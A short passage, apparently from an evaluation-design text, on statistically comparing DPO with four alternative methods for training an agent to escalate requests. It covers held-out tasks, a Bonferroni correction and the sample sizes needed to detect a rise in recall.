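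Finally, the comparison should use the same new tasks for every method, including kinds of request left out of training and ordinary questions that the agent should answer. Comparing DPO with four alternatives requires four tests, and each could show a false difference by chance. Dividing the 5% significance level by four corrects for this, but detecting a rise in recall from 0.50 to 0.75 then requires 83 escalation tasks per version of the agent instead of 58.
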